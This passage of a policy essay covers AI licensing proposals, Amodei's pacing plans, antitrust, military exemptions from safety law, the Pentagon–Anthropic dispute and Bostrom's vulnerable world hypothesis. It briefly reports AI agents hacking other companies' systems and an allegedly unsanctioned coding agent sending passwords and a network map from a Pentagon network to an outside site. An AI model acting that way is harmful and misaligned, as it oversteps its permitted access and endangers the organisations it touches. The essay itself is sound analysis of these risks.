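| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Developers that exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations and have either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Independent tests, a risk report every six months, incident reports | Yes, before or after release |

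Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. None of the three laws requires developers to get a licence. New York also requires large developers to register, but registration would amount to licensing only if the state could refuse developers that failed a safety test.

The EU comes closest to a licensing system. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But a company can release a new model without the Commission's approval. The Act also exempts military systems, so it does not give the Commission control over the developers Buterin trusts least.

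The state laws seem too light to entrench anyone. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the law's heaviest duties. The laws may instead be too weak to protect the public. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. He expects that any developer could, if it wanted to, satisfy the wording of such laws without becoming safer.

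### Eighteen days dark

In 2026 the American government restricted access to two of the world's most capable models without a licensing law. According to the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for 18 days while under export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on safety protocols for its present and future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change".

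The government also asked OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied. Yet the administration's executive order on AI disclaimed any mandatory licensing regime.

The restriction worked much like a licence for Anthropic, which needed official consent to serve its customers. But Anthropic had few of the protections a good licensing law would provide, such as a published standard, a deadline for a decision and an independent appeal. The worries about the models may have been well founded. Amodei himself considers an earlier version, Mythos Preview, proof that frontier AI poses real dangers to computer security. A public standard would have let outsiders judge whether those dangers justified the restriction.

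In his 2025 essay, Buterin warned that AI liability rules aimed at the wrong people could encourage governments and companies to collude in secretly restricting users, or to lock out whole regions of the world. The Anthropic case took place in public and under different powers, but it shows how quickly officials can cut off people who depend on a model, and that the state can control a rich incumbent as well as protect one. The Economic Security Project calls Anthropic the administration's most defiant AI critic and says that it cooperated "because it had to", which other companies will have noticed. Anthropic now calls the arrangement a possible "template for effective global coordination".

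The government in this case already had the power to block a model, although opponents of licensing can cite the case as evidence that governments should not have it. A law could limit that power by stating when officials may use it and requiring them to prove that blocking a model is justified. Officials might then use it more often, however, because doing so would be routine.

### Pacing the frontier

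Amodei had mainly supported transparency laws, but in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that they were no longer enough and proposed regulating AI as the FAA regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a model's release, but only over those four dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism.

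Flying has become extremely safe, which makes aviation an encouraging model for licensing. But Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners. The cost of designing an airliner would explain much of this duopoly even without certification. The FAA also lets Boeing staff do part of the certification work, and it certified the 737 MAX without fully understanding its flight-control software. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes are a more worrying precedent for AI than the duopoly, because even fewer people outside AI companies understand the product.

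Amodei also compares AI to drugs, but in the same essay he complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, partly because regulators assume that most drugs will fail. He wants them to move faster as AI improves medicine. An AI agency could easily become just as slow and as quick to assume failure.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slowing AI progress. Under his plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with China. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce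 the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed private organizations would test it.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
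- A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop its successors.
- Developers would have to improve their safety measures before going beyond set levels of capability.

The second and fifth principles come closest to licensing. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release, after a defined administrative process. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the government could also stop training if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards. The June proposal covered only release, so within five months Amodei had extended his proposed government veto to research.

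A narrower bill that Anthropic drafted in between would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These thresholds match California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accused the company of letting technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. A high threshold leaves the public exposed to smaller disasters, but it also gives officials fewer excuses to shut down a developer they dislike.

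Anthropic has voluntarily adopted weaker versions of some of these rules. It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, except for safety research. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial", since leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

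Amodei still opposes a complete pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants, with Sanders, to permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban would at least treat everyone the same, whereas Amodei's rules would let only the companies that pass the tests keep working towards the technology that d/acc supporters fear.

### Would pacing shut out newcomers?

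Critics on the right and in business call the plan a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a restriction a company accepts voluntarily gives it a competitive advantage once the state imposes it on rivals who find it harder to bear. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption to form a cartel. He also said METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example, was too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

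Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a complaint closer to Buterin's. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it off. This is unfair to the June essay, which discusses abuses of state power at length, but designing "protective measures" against favouritism is harder than promising them.

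A post giving Anthropic's side in the archive of The Code replies that the company tries to make rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. California's law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties. Anthropic recommends stricter tests for the most capable models, and its preferred form of pacing would hold back those models without constraining developers that are catching up.

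The reply is persuasive about companies some way behind the leader. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a smaller rival, and only the leader has to wait 90 days before using its new model for research. The rival can use most of that time to catch up, but once it does, it must accept the same limits. Pacing therefore makes it easier for rivals to reach the frontier but harder for them to overtake the companies already there. That might make rivals less attractive to investors who hope to fund the next leader.

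The benefit also depends on who sets the pace. Newcomers can at least argue their case to a public agency and challenge its decision in court, whereas leading companies that set the pace together can choose limits that suit themselves. American antitrust law prohibits most agreements between competitors to restrict output, whatever their motive. Townhall quotes Amodei saying that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the discussions.

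The lawyer Nicholas Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that companies may avoid such cooperation for fear of antitrust investigations. His *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warns that the law might also prevent a coordinated pause. An article in Lawfare suggests that American regulators could promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition, and that Congress could create legal safe harbours for it.

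There is a good case for exempting companies from antitrust law when they share ways of testing models or warn one another about a newly discovered danger. The companies don't have to agree on how fast to develop AI to do these things, and they could publish most of the results for newcomers to use. An agreement on pace is riskier, because it would affect customers the same way an ordinary cartel does if the safety claims were exaggerated. Yet ProMarket reports that the AI industry has asked for an antitrust exemption to coordinate its own regulation. A broad exemption would remove one of newcomers' main protections.

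Antitrust law offers much less protection against a bad licensing law. American courts generally allow companies to lobby for rules that hurt their rivals, and obeying such a rule does not make a company part of a cartel. Lawmakers would have to protect competition in the licensing law itself, for example by forbidding the agency to consider how many developers the market needs. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) recommend a wider set of tools, including public alternatives to private AI and regulation like that of networks and utilities. These could help newcomers obtain computing power, since a lack of it is usually a greater obstacle than paperwork.

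### What compliance costs

Nobody yet has good evidence on whether frontier AI rules keep companies out of the market. California's law took effect only in January 2026, and very few companies are large enough to be subject to all of its requirements. The best evidence comes from other industries, which are imperfect comparisons.

The EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, gives the critics some support. Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors estimated in 2022 that it caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. But the law applied to tiny companies as well as to Google. Frontier AI laws exempt nearly all companies that small, so they should do much less to keep new companies out.

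Thorough oversight can be expensive. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which would be 40 percent of revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. No law requires anyone to match this, and a company with fewer models would need fewer evaluators. But if regulators came to treat Anthropic's arrangements as the standard, crossing the threshold could be very costly for a challenger.

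Training costs remain a larger barrier for most newcomers, few of whom could afford a machine like xAI's Colossus. Townhall puts Anthropic's total losses from 2021 to 2025 at $10 billion to $15 billion. A start-up that can raise that much can probably pay for audits as well. Anthropic's June proposal would also have exempted even a well-funded start-up like Safe Superintelligence until it earned $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research in a single year.

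Delay could harm small developers more than the direct costs of licensing. A rich laboratory can sell its existing models while it waits three months for a decision, but a start-up whose only model is under review may run out of money. The licensing agency could help by setting deadlines and testing small developers' models first. Approving models automatically when a deadline passes would protect these developers further, but it would be reckless for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

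*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate competently if needed. That would mean hiring experts and learning to test models before giving an agency the power to refuse them. D/acc supporters have reason to like this approach, since it delays creating a gatekeeper. But while Congress waits, the Commerce Department can still use export controls, as it did with Anthropic, and a developer has to negotiate with whoever is in office.

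## Do AI safety rules exempt militaries, and does that defeat them?

Licensing laws and export controls apply mainly to companies. In his 2025 essay, Buterin complained that AI regulation leaves out the organizations he considers most dangerous. His argument runs as follows:

- Militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI.
- Any safety rule that a government passes will, by default, exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it.
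- Safety rules therefore miss the greatest danger.

Buterin still wanted governments to write rules, but ones that avoid the problem. He admitted that legal liability, the first remedy he suggested, would not constrain militaries or anyone else above the law. MEXC's *Can ‘AI safety’ be used as a global dominance tool?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 he argued that safety regulations become fragile if they always exempt national security organizations. He also feared that "AI safety" would become indistinguishable from the belief that one's own company or country deserves to run the world.

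### What the legal texts exempt

The EU's AI Act has the clearest exemption. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organization uses them. The exemption therefore also covers a private contractor that builds a targeting system for an army.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the Act still applies to that system. Selling to a military would not exempt OpenAI from the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A defence ministry that trained a model for itself could be exempt, however. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that the Act also excludes research and development before a system or model reaches the market, and a secret military model might never reach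 it.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the EU's reasons for exempting military AI. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the EU considers public international law the better framework for military AI. But international law mostly governs how armies fight. For example, it forbids them to attack civilians, whether or not they use AI. No treaty limits how capable an AI an army may train or requires the army to check that it can control that AI.

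The exemption may be narrower than it looks. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, it is hard to reconcile with earlier European case law, and national security is hard to separate from public security. Police work falls under the Act, so a government that used one system for both counter-terrorism and ordinary policing could not exempt it simply by calling it a national security system.

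The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, has exemptions at least as broad. It excludes national defence altogether. Countries also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

American federal policy has separate rules for military and civilian agencies. The White House's 2025 guidance on how agencies should use AI excludes national security systems. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on those systems, which AGORA republishes as *National Security Memorandum on AI*, was accompanied by a framework that prohibited some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Trump has since issued his own directive, and CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves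 Unresolved* suggests next steps for Congress. So the American military has rules on AI, but the president, who commands it, also writes those rules and can change them without a vote in Congress.

An executive order of June 2026 asked AI companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, has a central role in reviewing them (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026) and shares the work with civilian departments (text of the order, published by CNAS, 2026). The NSA's knowledge of hacking makes it a sensible choice for finding dangerous cyber capabilities, but the reviews also give it an early look at capabilities that it has its own uses for.

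The Constitution prevents American states from regulating the federal government, including the Pentagon. California's SB 53 goes further by excluding lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a company doesn't have to plan for what the army might lawfully do with its model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026, has no military exemption in its four main commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them. Companies promise to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of the board. Taken literally, these promises apply to models built for the army too. But they are voluntary and place no duties on the army.

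| Text | Treatment of military AI | What this means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Express exemption | Covers systems that also have civilian uses |
| Council of Europe convention | Express exemption | Excludes defence; countries may also exclude national security |
| White House guidance for agencies (2025) | Express exemption | Leaves national security systems to separate rules |
| Presidential memorandums on national security AI | Coverage | The president can rewrite them |
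| California's SB 53 | Express exemption for lawful federal activity | Companies still have duties when they sell to the army |
| White House accord (2026) | Silence in its main commitments | Companies make voluntary promises; the army makes none |

Buterin is largely right about exemptions for militaries but less right about the companies close to them, because the exemptions depend on an AI system's purpose, not its maker's military connections. A defence contractor that also sells AI to the public has to follow the same rules as its competitors for those sales.

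### Are militaries the most likely source of disaster?

Buterin bases his distrust of militaries partly on the history of biological research. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people and was largely disguised as civilian research. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without it. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

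That history supports Buterin's view that militaries are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. It also shows how secrecy makes an accident worse. Local doctors had to treat the victims without knowing what had happened, and other laboratories could not learn from the missing filter.

Civilian laboratories have had fatal accidents too. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, probably caught smallpox from a laboratory in the same building. She is the last person known to have died of the disease. The Sverdlovsk accident differed mainly in scale. The Soviet army was making anthrax by the tonne for use as a weapon, and no university or company had any reason to make that much.

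With frontier AI, companies do have the reason, and they have the means because they own most of the computing power. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Reuters reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. These incidents are evidence that the danger does not begin with the military, although armies may have had similar accidents and kept them secret.

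It can also be hard to classify an AI accident as civilian or military. In October 2026 WIRED alleged that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon network. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) reports that the agent ran there for about two months and appeared to send passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The network was unclassified, and Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If they are true, a civilian product caused a military security failure, and better civilian or military rules might have prevented it.

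Buterin also cites the spread of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza as evidence. Drones that find their own targets and software that recommends whom to bomb are extremely dangerous to the people under attack, but they are far from superintelligence, and an army can use them without being able to build anything close to frontier AI.

His claim about militaries works better as a forecast than as a description of AI today. If armies connect frontier models to weapons, they will do it in secret and under pressure from an enemy who might do it first. A misbehaving model in a company's data centre can do serious damage by hacking, but one in charge of missiles could do it without hacking anything. How much of the total risk comes from militaries therefore depends on how extensively and how soon they connect models to weapons, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

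### Can treaties bind armed forces?

Governments can agree to limit their militaries even when domestic safety laws exempt those militaries. They have agreed to limits on the most destructive weapons, with mixed results.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging example because it bans a whole class of weapons, including for militaries, but has no inspectors, which allowed the Soviet Union to expand its programme after signing. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

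The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has worked much better. Members must declare their stockpiles and let international inspectors watch them being destroyed. In 2023 the United States finished destroying the last of the declared stockpiles, which had totalled about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors also visit civilian factories, because many chemicals used in weapons have ordinary uses too. The system is weaker against members that lie. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but investigators appointed by the UN and the treaty's inspectorate found that its forces used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

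Nuclear treaties have bound even the strongest militaries. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases to check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to the military exemption Buterin fears, because it lets five of the most powerful countries keep their nuclear weapons while inspectors check that the other members don't build any. Even with that exemption, only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

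Inspectors could check chemical stockpiles and missiles because they could find and count them. Biological weapons are harder to inspect because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ from almost nothing. AI has features of both. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, as Plan A proposes, but an army could copy a trained model in an afternoon, and the same chips can run a hospital's software or an army's.

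A treaty on military AI would therefore have to control the training of new models, since inspectors would have little hope of finding every copy of an old one. It would also have to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. The superpowers accepted comparable inspections for missiles, but only after four decades of the Cold War. Negotiators needed more than a decade to finish the chemical weapons treaty. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there may not be that much time to negotiate an AI treaty.

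Smaller agreements are easier to reach. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other is complying, but both have an obvious interest in complying. The agreement also shows that a military exemption is a political choice that governments can reverse.

### Do armies inherit civilian safety rules?

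A military that buys its AI from regulated companies gets some of the benefit of the regulation. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon uses commercial frontier models on classified systems and GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform. Soldiers who use Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, have tried OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. If a civilian law made OpenAI test whether a new model deceives its developers, and OpenAI found and fixed a problem, the military's version would normally include the fix. Generals would want that fix because they don't want a disobedient AI any more than civilians do.

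Civilian safety tests provide less benefit when the military modifies the model. GenAI.mil offers models tuned for government use, and additional training can undo a model's safeguards or alter its behaviour in ways the original tests would not reveal. A civilian regulator would have to test the military version separately, and the exemptions allow the military to refuse.

Militaries also object to some safeguards. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it held a $200 million Pentagon contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's technology a "significant supply chain risk" (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit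 Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). The Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days and told contractors not to use it in their work for the department.

Claude was not easy to replace. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites reports that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing of Iran. But by September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He said it had been a mistake to depend on any one company's model.

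The courts have split. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations. She found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticizing them, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She noted that days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had suggested forcing it to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. But her ruling left the government free to choose another supplier, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026).

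In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. That law covers the risk that somebody might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualifies. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them saying that the answer depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

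The case isn't over. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, 2026), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

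If the appeals court's ruling stands, it is worse for safety than the exemptions in Buterin's argument, because it lets the Pentagon shut out a supplier for building its own limits into its product, while an exemption lets an army ignore a safety rule. Anthropic directly lost a $200 million contract and says the whole affair has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other suppliers will have noticed. On 20 November, Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quoted Michael still complaining that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its software for weapons development.

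The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Elected officials and the law should decide what an army may do, and letting a software company veto military operations would create its own problems for a democracy. Buterin does not trust Anthropic with that decision either. In March, according to MEXC, he asked why the company should decide which safety measures suit everybody else. Congress could settle the question by prohibiting the two uses itself. A company that trained its model to obey the law would then be in a much stronger position than one enforcing its own contract.

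The dispute is a problem for d/acc because competition made it easier for the Pentagon to get what it wanted. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI. A company with the only frontier model would have had far more bargaining power, at least until the government took it over. Having many developers stops any one from dominating, but it also lets a powerful customer choose the one with the fewest objections.

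Military buying from regulated companies therefore protects people much better against misaligned AI than against tyranny. An army and its suppliers both want AI that does what it's told, but so does a would-be dictator, and mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are two of the tools he would need most.

### How much does a partial rule help?

A safety rule that exempts the military can still reduce the danger from everyone else. Let *m* be the military's share of the total risk, and suppose that a rule halves the rest. Total risk then falls by (1 − *m*)/2. If the military accounts for 30 percent of the risk, the rule cuts the total by 35 percent, and few people would say the exemption defeats it. The cut is only 10 percent if the military accounts for 80 percent of the risk.

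Even the smaller reduction would be worth having if the rule had few drawbacks. But the calculation holds only if nobody responds to the rule by moving dangerous work into exempt military programmes. Suppose a fraction *s* of the civilian risk comes from projects that move, and moving makes each project *k* times as dangerous, perhaps because secrecy prevents outsiders from spotting mistakes. The reduction in total risk is then (1 − *m*)(1 + *s* − 2*ks*)/2. The table gives examples with invented numbers.

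| What happens to civilian projects | Military share of risk is 30% | Military share of risk is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None move | Risk falls 35% | Risk falls 10% |
| One-fifth move and are as dangerous as before | Risk falls 28% | Risk falls 8% |
| One-fifth move and become twice as dangerous | Risk falls 14% | Risk falls 4% |
| Half move and become twice as dangerous | Risk rises 17.5% | Risk rises 5% |

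If work becomes twice as dangerous when it moves to the military, the rule does more harm than good once the work that moves accounts for over a third of the civilian risk. This threshold doesn't depend on the military's initial share of the risk. Someone who agrees with Buterin that militaries are the greatest danger could therefore still support a rule that exempts them, as long as it doesn't push much work to them.

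How much AI work would move to the military depends on how strict the rule is. A company is unlikely to give up its civilian customers to avoid publishing a safety plan. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, and investors did not pay that for its military sales. Transparency laws like California's should therefore move very little work. But if a ban on superintelligence exempted the military, an army laboratory would be the only legal place to build it, and researchers and investors who still wanted to would have to go there. So the people who want the strictest rules have the most reason to insist that the rules cover the armed forces.

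The calculation also leaves out the benefit to militaries of buying safer models. Suppose that no work moves to the military and that better civilian models cut the military's risk by a quarter. If the military accounts for 80 percent of the total risk, the overall reduction rises from 10 percent to 30 percent, and most of it comes from the military, which the rule doesn't cover. Whether a quarter is realistic depends on how much the military changes the models it buys and what it connects them to.

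### Why the objection is hardest on national projects

The Pentagon still gets its frontier AI from companies that have civilian customers and must obey civilian laws. A national project like the one Aschenbrenner describes could end that arrangement, because the government could classify all frontier development as national security work. If it did, nearly all of the risk would come from military work, and a safety rule that exempted military work would achieve almost nothing.

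Most protections in current law would disappear along with the civilian market. The EU could not regulate an American government model that was not offered for sale in Europe. California's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude the project's lawful activities. Companies could keep their promises under the White House accord while the most dangerous work went on elsewhere. The president would set the remaining rules while also being in charge of the project.

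Supporters of a national project can reply that Congress could create a civilian agency to run it, as it did for nuclear weapons. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the weapons programme from the army. But civilian control did not bring independent safety regulation, because the commission regulated itself. When Congress broke up the commission in 1974, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission got authority over commercial reactors but not over the weapons plants.

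The plants continued to supervise themselves, with poor results. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, to look for environmental crimes. The company that ran it later pleaded guilty. By then Congress had created an independent safety board for the weapons sites. The board has experts with security clearances and can publish its findings, but it can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject.

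Congress could give an AI project a stronger board, with inspectors who hold security clearances, are appointed independently of the president, report to both parties and can stop a training run. This would answer much of Buterin's objection, because the project would no longer be exempt. But the board would have to keep its power the first time the inspectors wanted to stop a run and the generals believed that China was about to win. The weapons plants had no such board during the decades when the United States was most afraid of falling behind.

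The objection applies less to an international laboratory. Its members would promise one another not to train rival systems, and that promise would be worthless if it exempted their armies, so negotiators would have to address military projects from the start. A licensing regime falls in between. It can exempt the army and still do some good while the army depends on licensed companies, but the benefit shrinks as the army learns to train its own frontier models.

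The objection that AI safety rules exempt militaries is a reason for limits that an army cannot opt out of, which is why Buterin prefers controls built into the chips themselves over a legal order to shut down. It is not a reason to have no rules, since deregulating companies would leave armies just as unregulated.

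## Can many developers be safe if one failure could be fatal?

Even if governments agreed on limits for every army and company, they would still have to decide how many organizations should build frontier AI. People who want only one argue that each additional developer adds another chance that somebody will build an AI that kills everyone or takes permanent control. One such failure would be catastrophic, however careful the other developers were.

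### A black ball in the urn

The argument applies an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck. People couldn't put a black ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

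Nuclear weapons are an example of what he means by luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one, a few people would have destroyed cities, and no government could have collected all the glass in time to stop them.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from secretly doing something very illegal, countries have no reliable way to solve dangerous problems together, and people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad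 as killing 15 percent of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability. Each has a plausible counterpart in AI, and having fewer developers would help much more with some than with others.

| Kind of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | A counterpart in AI | Would fewer developers help? |
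|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Anyone can train a dangerous AI cheaply | Only until the hardware becomes cheap |
| Powerful actors gain by taking destructive risks | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Countries or companies rush unsafe AI to avoid losing | Yes, if all the serious rivals are included |
| Many small harms add up | A much worse version of global warming | Millions of businesses each hand a little more control to AI | Very little |
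| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A careful developer misjudges its first superintelligence | Partly, since there would be fewer attempts |

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, worried about the first kind. She thought a very large number of people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build a safe version, especially if making AGI safe turned out to be much harder than building it. She also doubted that the leading organizations could keep their software secret from determined thieves.

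Bostrom pictures inventors as "a throng of scuffling prospectors", all reaching into the urn at once. A cautious first developer may achieve little if less cautious ones soon get the same technology. The argument therefore supports controlling everyone who could build a dangerous AI, which goes much further than merging one country's companies. If there were four American developers and two Chinese ones, merging the American ones would still leave three developers.

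The hypothesis is also a challenge to d/acc from Bostrom, who in 2002 proposed differential technological development, one of d/acc's main ideas. He still thinks this is worth trying, but says it can't solve the problem alone if protection remains much harder than destruction. His general solution is much stronger policing and global governance. In one version, everyone in the world would wear a device with cameras and microphones. He calculates that this would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to $140 per person a year.

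Bostrom does not conclude that governments should build such a system. He grants that a world government would create a "single point of failure", because an extreme ideology or a special interest group might capture it and prevent any further political change. This is close to Buterin's objection. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* leaves open which danger is greater.

### What each extra developer adds

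In a simple model, each developer independently has the same chance *p* of building a fatal AI. The chance that all *n* developers avoid disaster is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 2 percent, an invented figure, that chance is 2 percent for one developer, 9.6 percent for five and 33 percent for twenty.

D/acc supporters would want to include the risk of tyranny. Suppose that tyranny is as bad as extinction and can arise only under a single project. Let *t* be the chance that a single project becomes tyrannical if it avoids causing extinction. The single project is the worse choice when *t* exceeds 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup>, which is the extinction risk from the other *n* − 1 developers. With *p* at 2 percent, the threshold is about 7.8 percent if the alternative is five developers and 32 percent if it is twenty.

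These thresholds depend heavily on how dangerous each developer is:

| Risk from each developer | Extinction risk with five | Extinction risk with twenty | Single project is worse than five if its tyranny risk exceeds | Single project is worse than twenty if its tyranny risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 7.8% | 32% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 34% | 86% |

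Someone who thinks each developer is very unlikely to cause extinction should therefore reject a single project even if it has only a small chance of becoming tyrannical, while someone who puts each developer's risk at 10 percent should accept one even if it is quite likely to become tyrannical. If tyranny is considered only half as bad as extinction, the thresholds in the middle row double, to about 15.5 percent and 64 percent.

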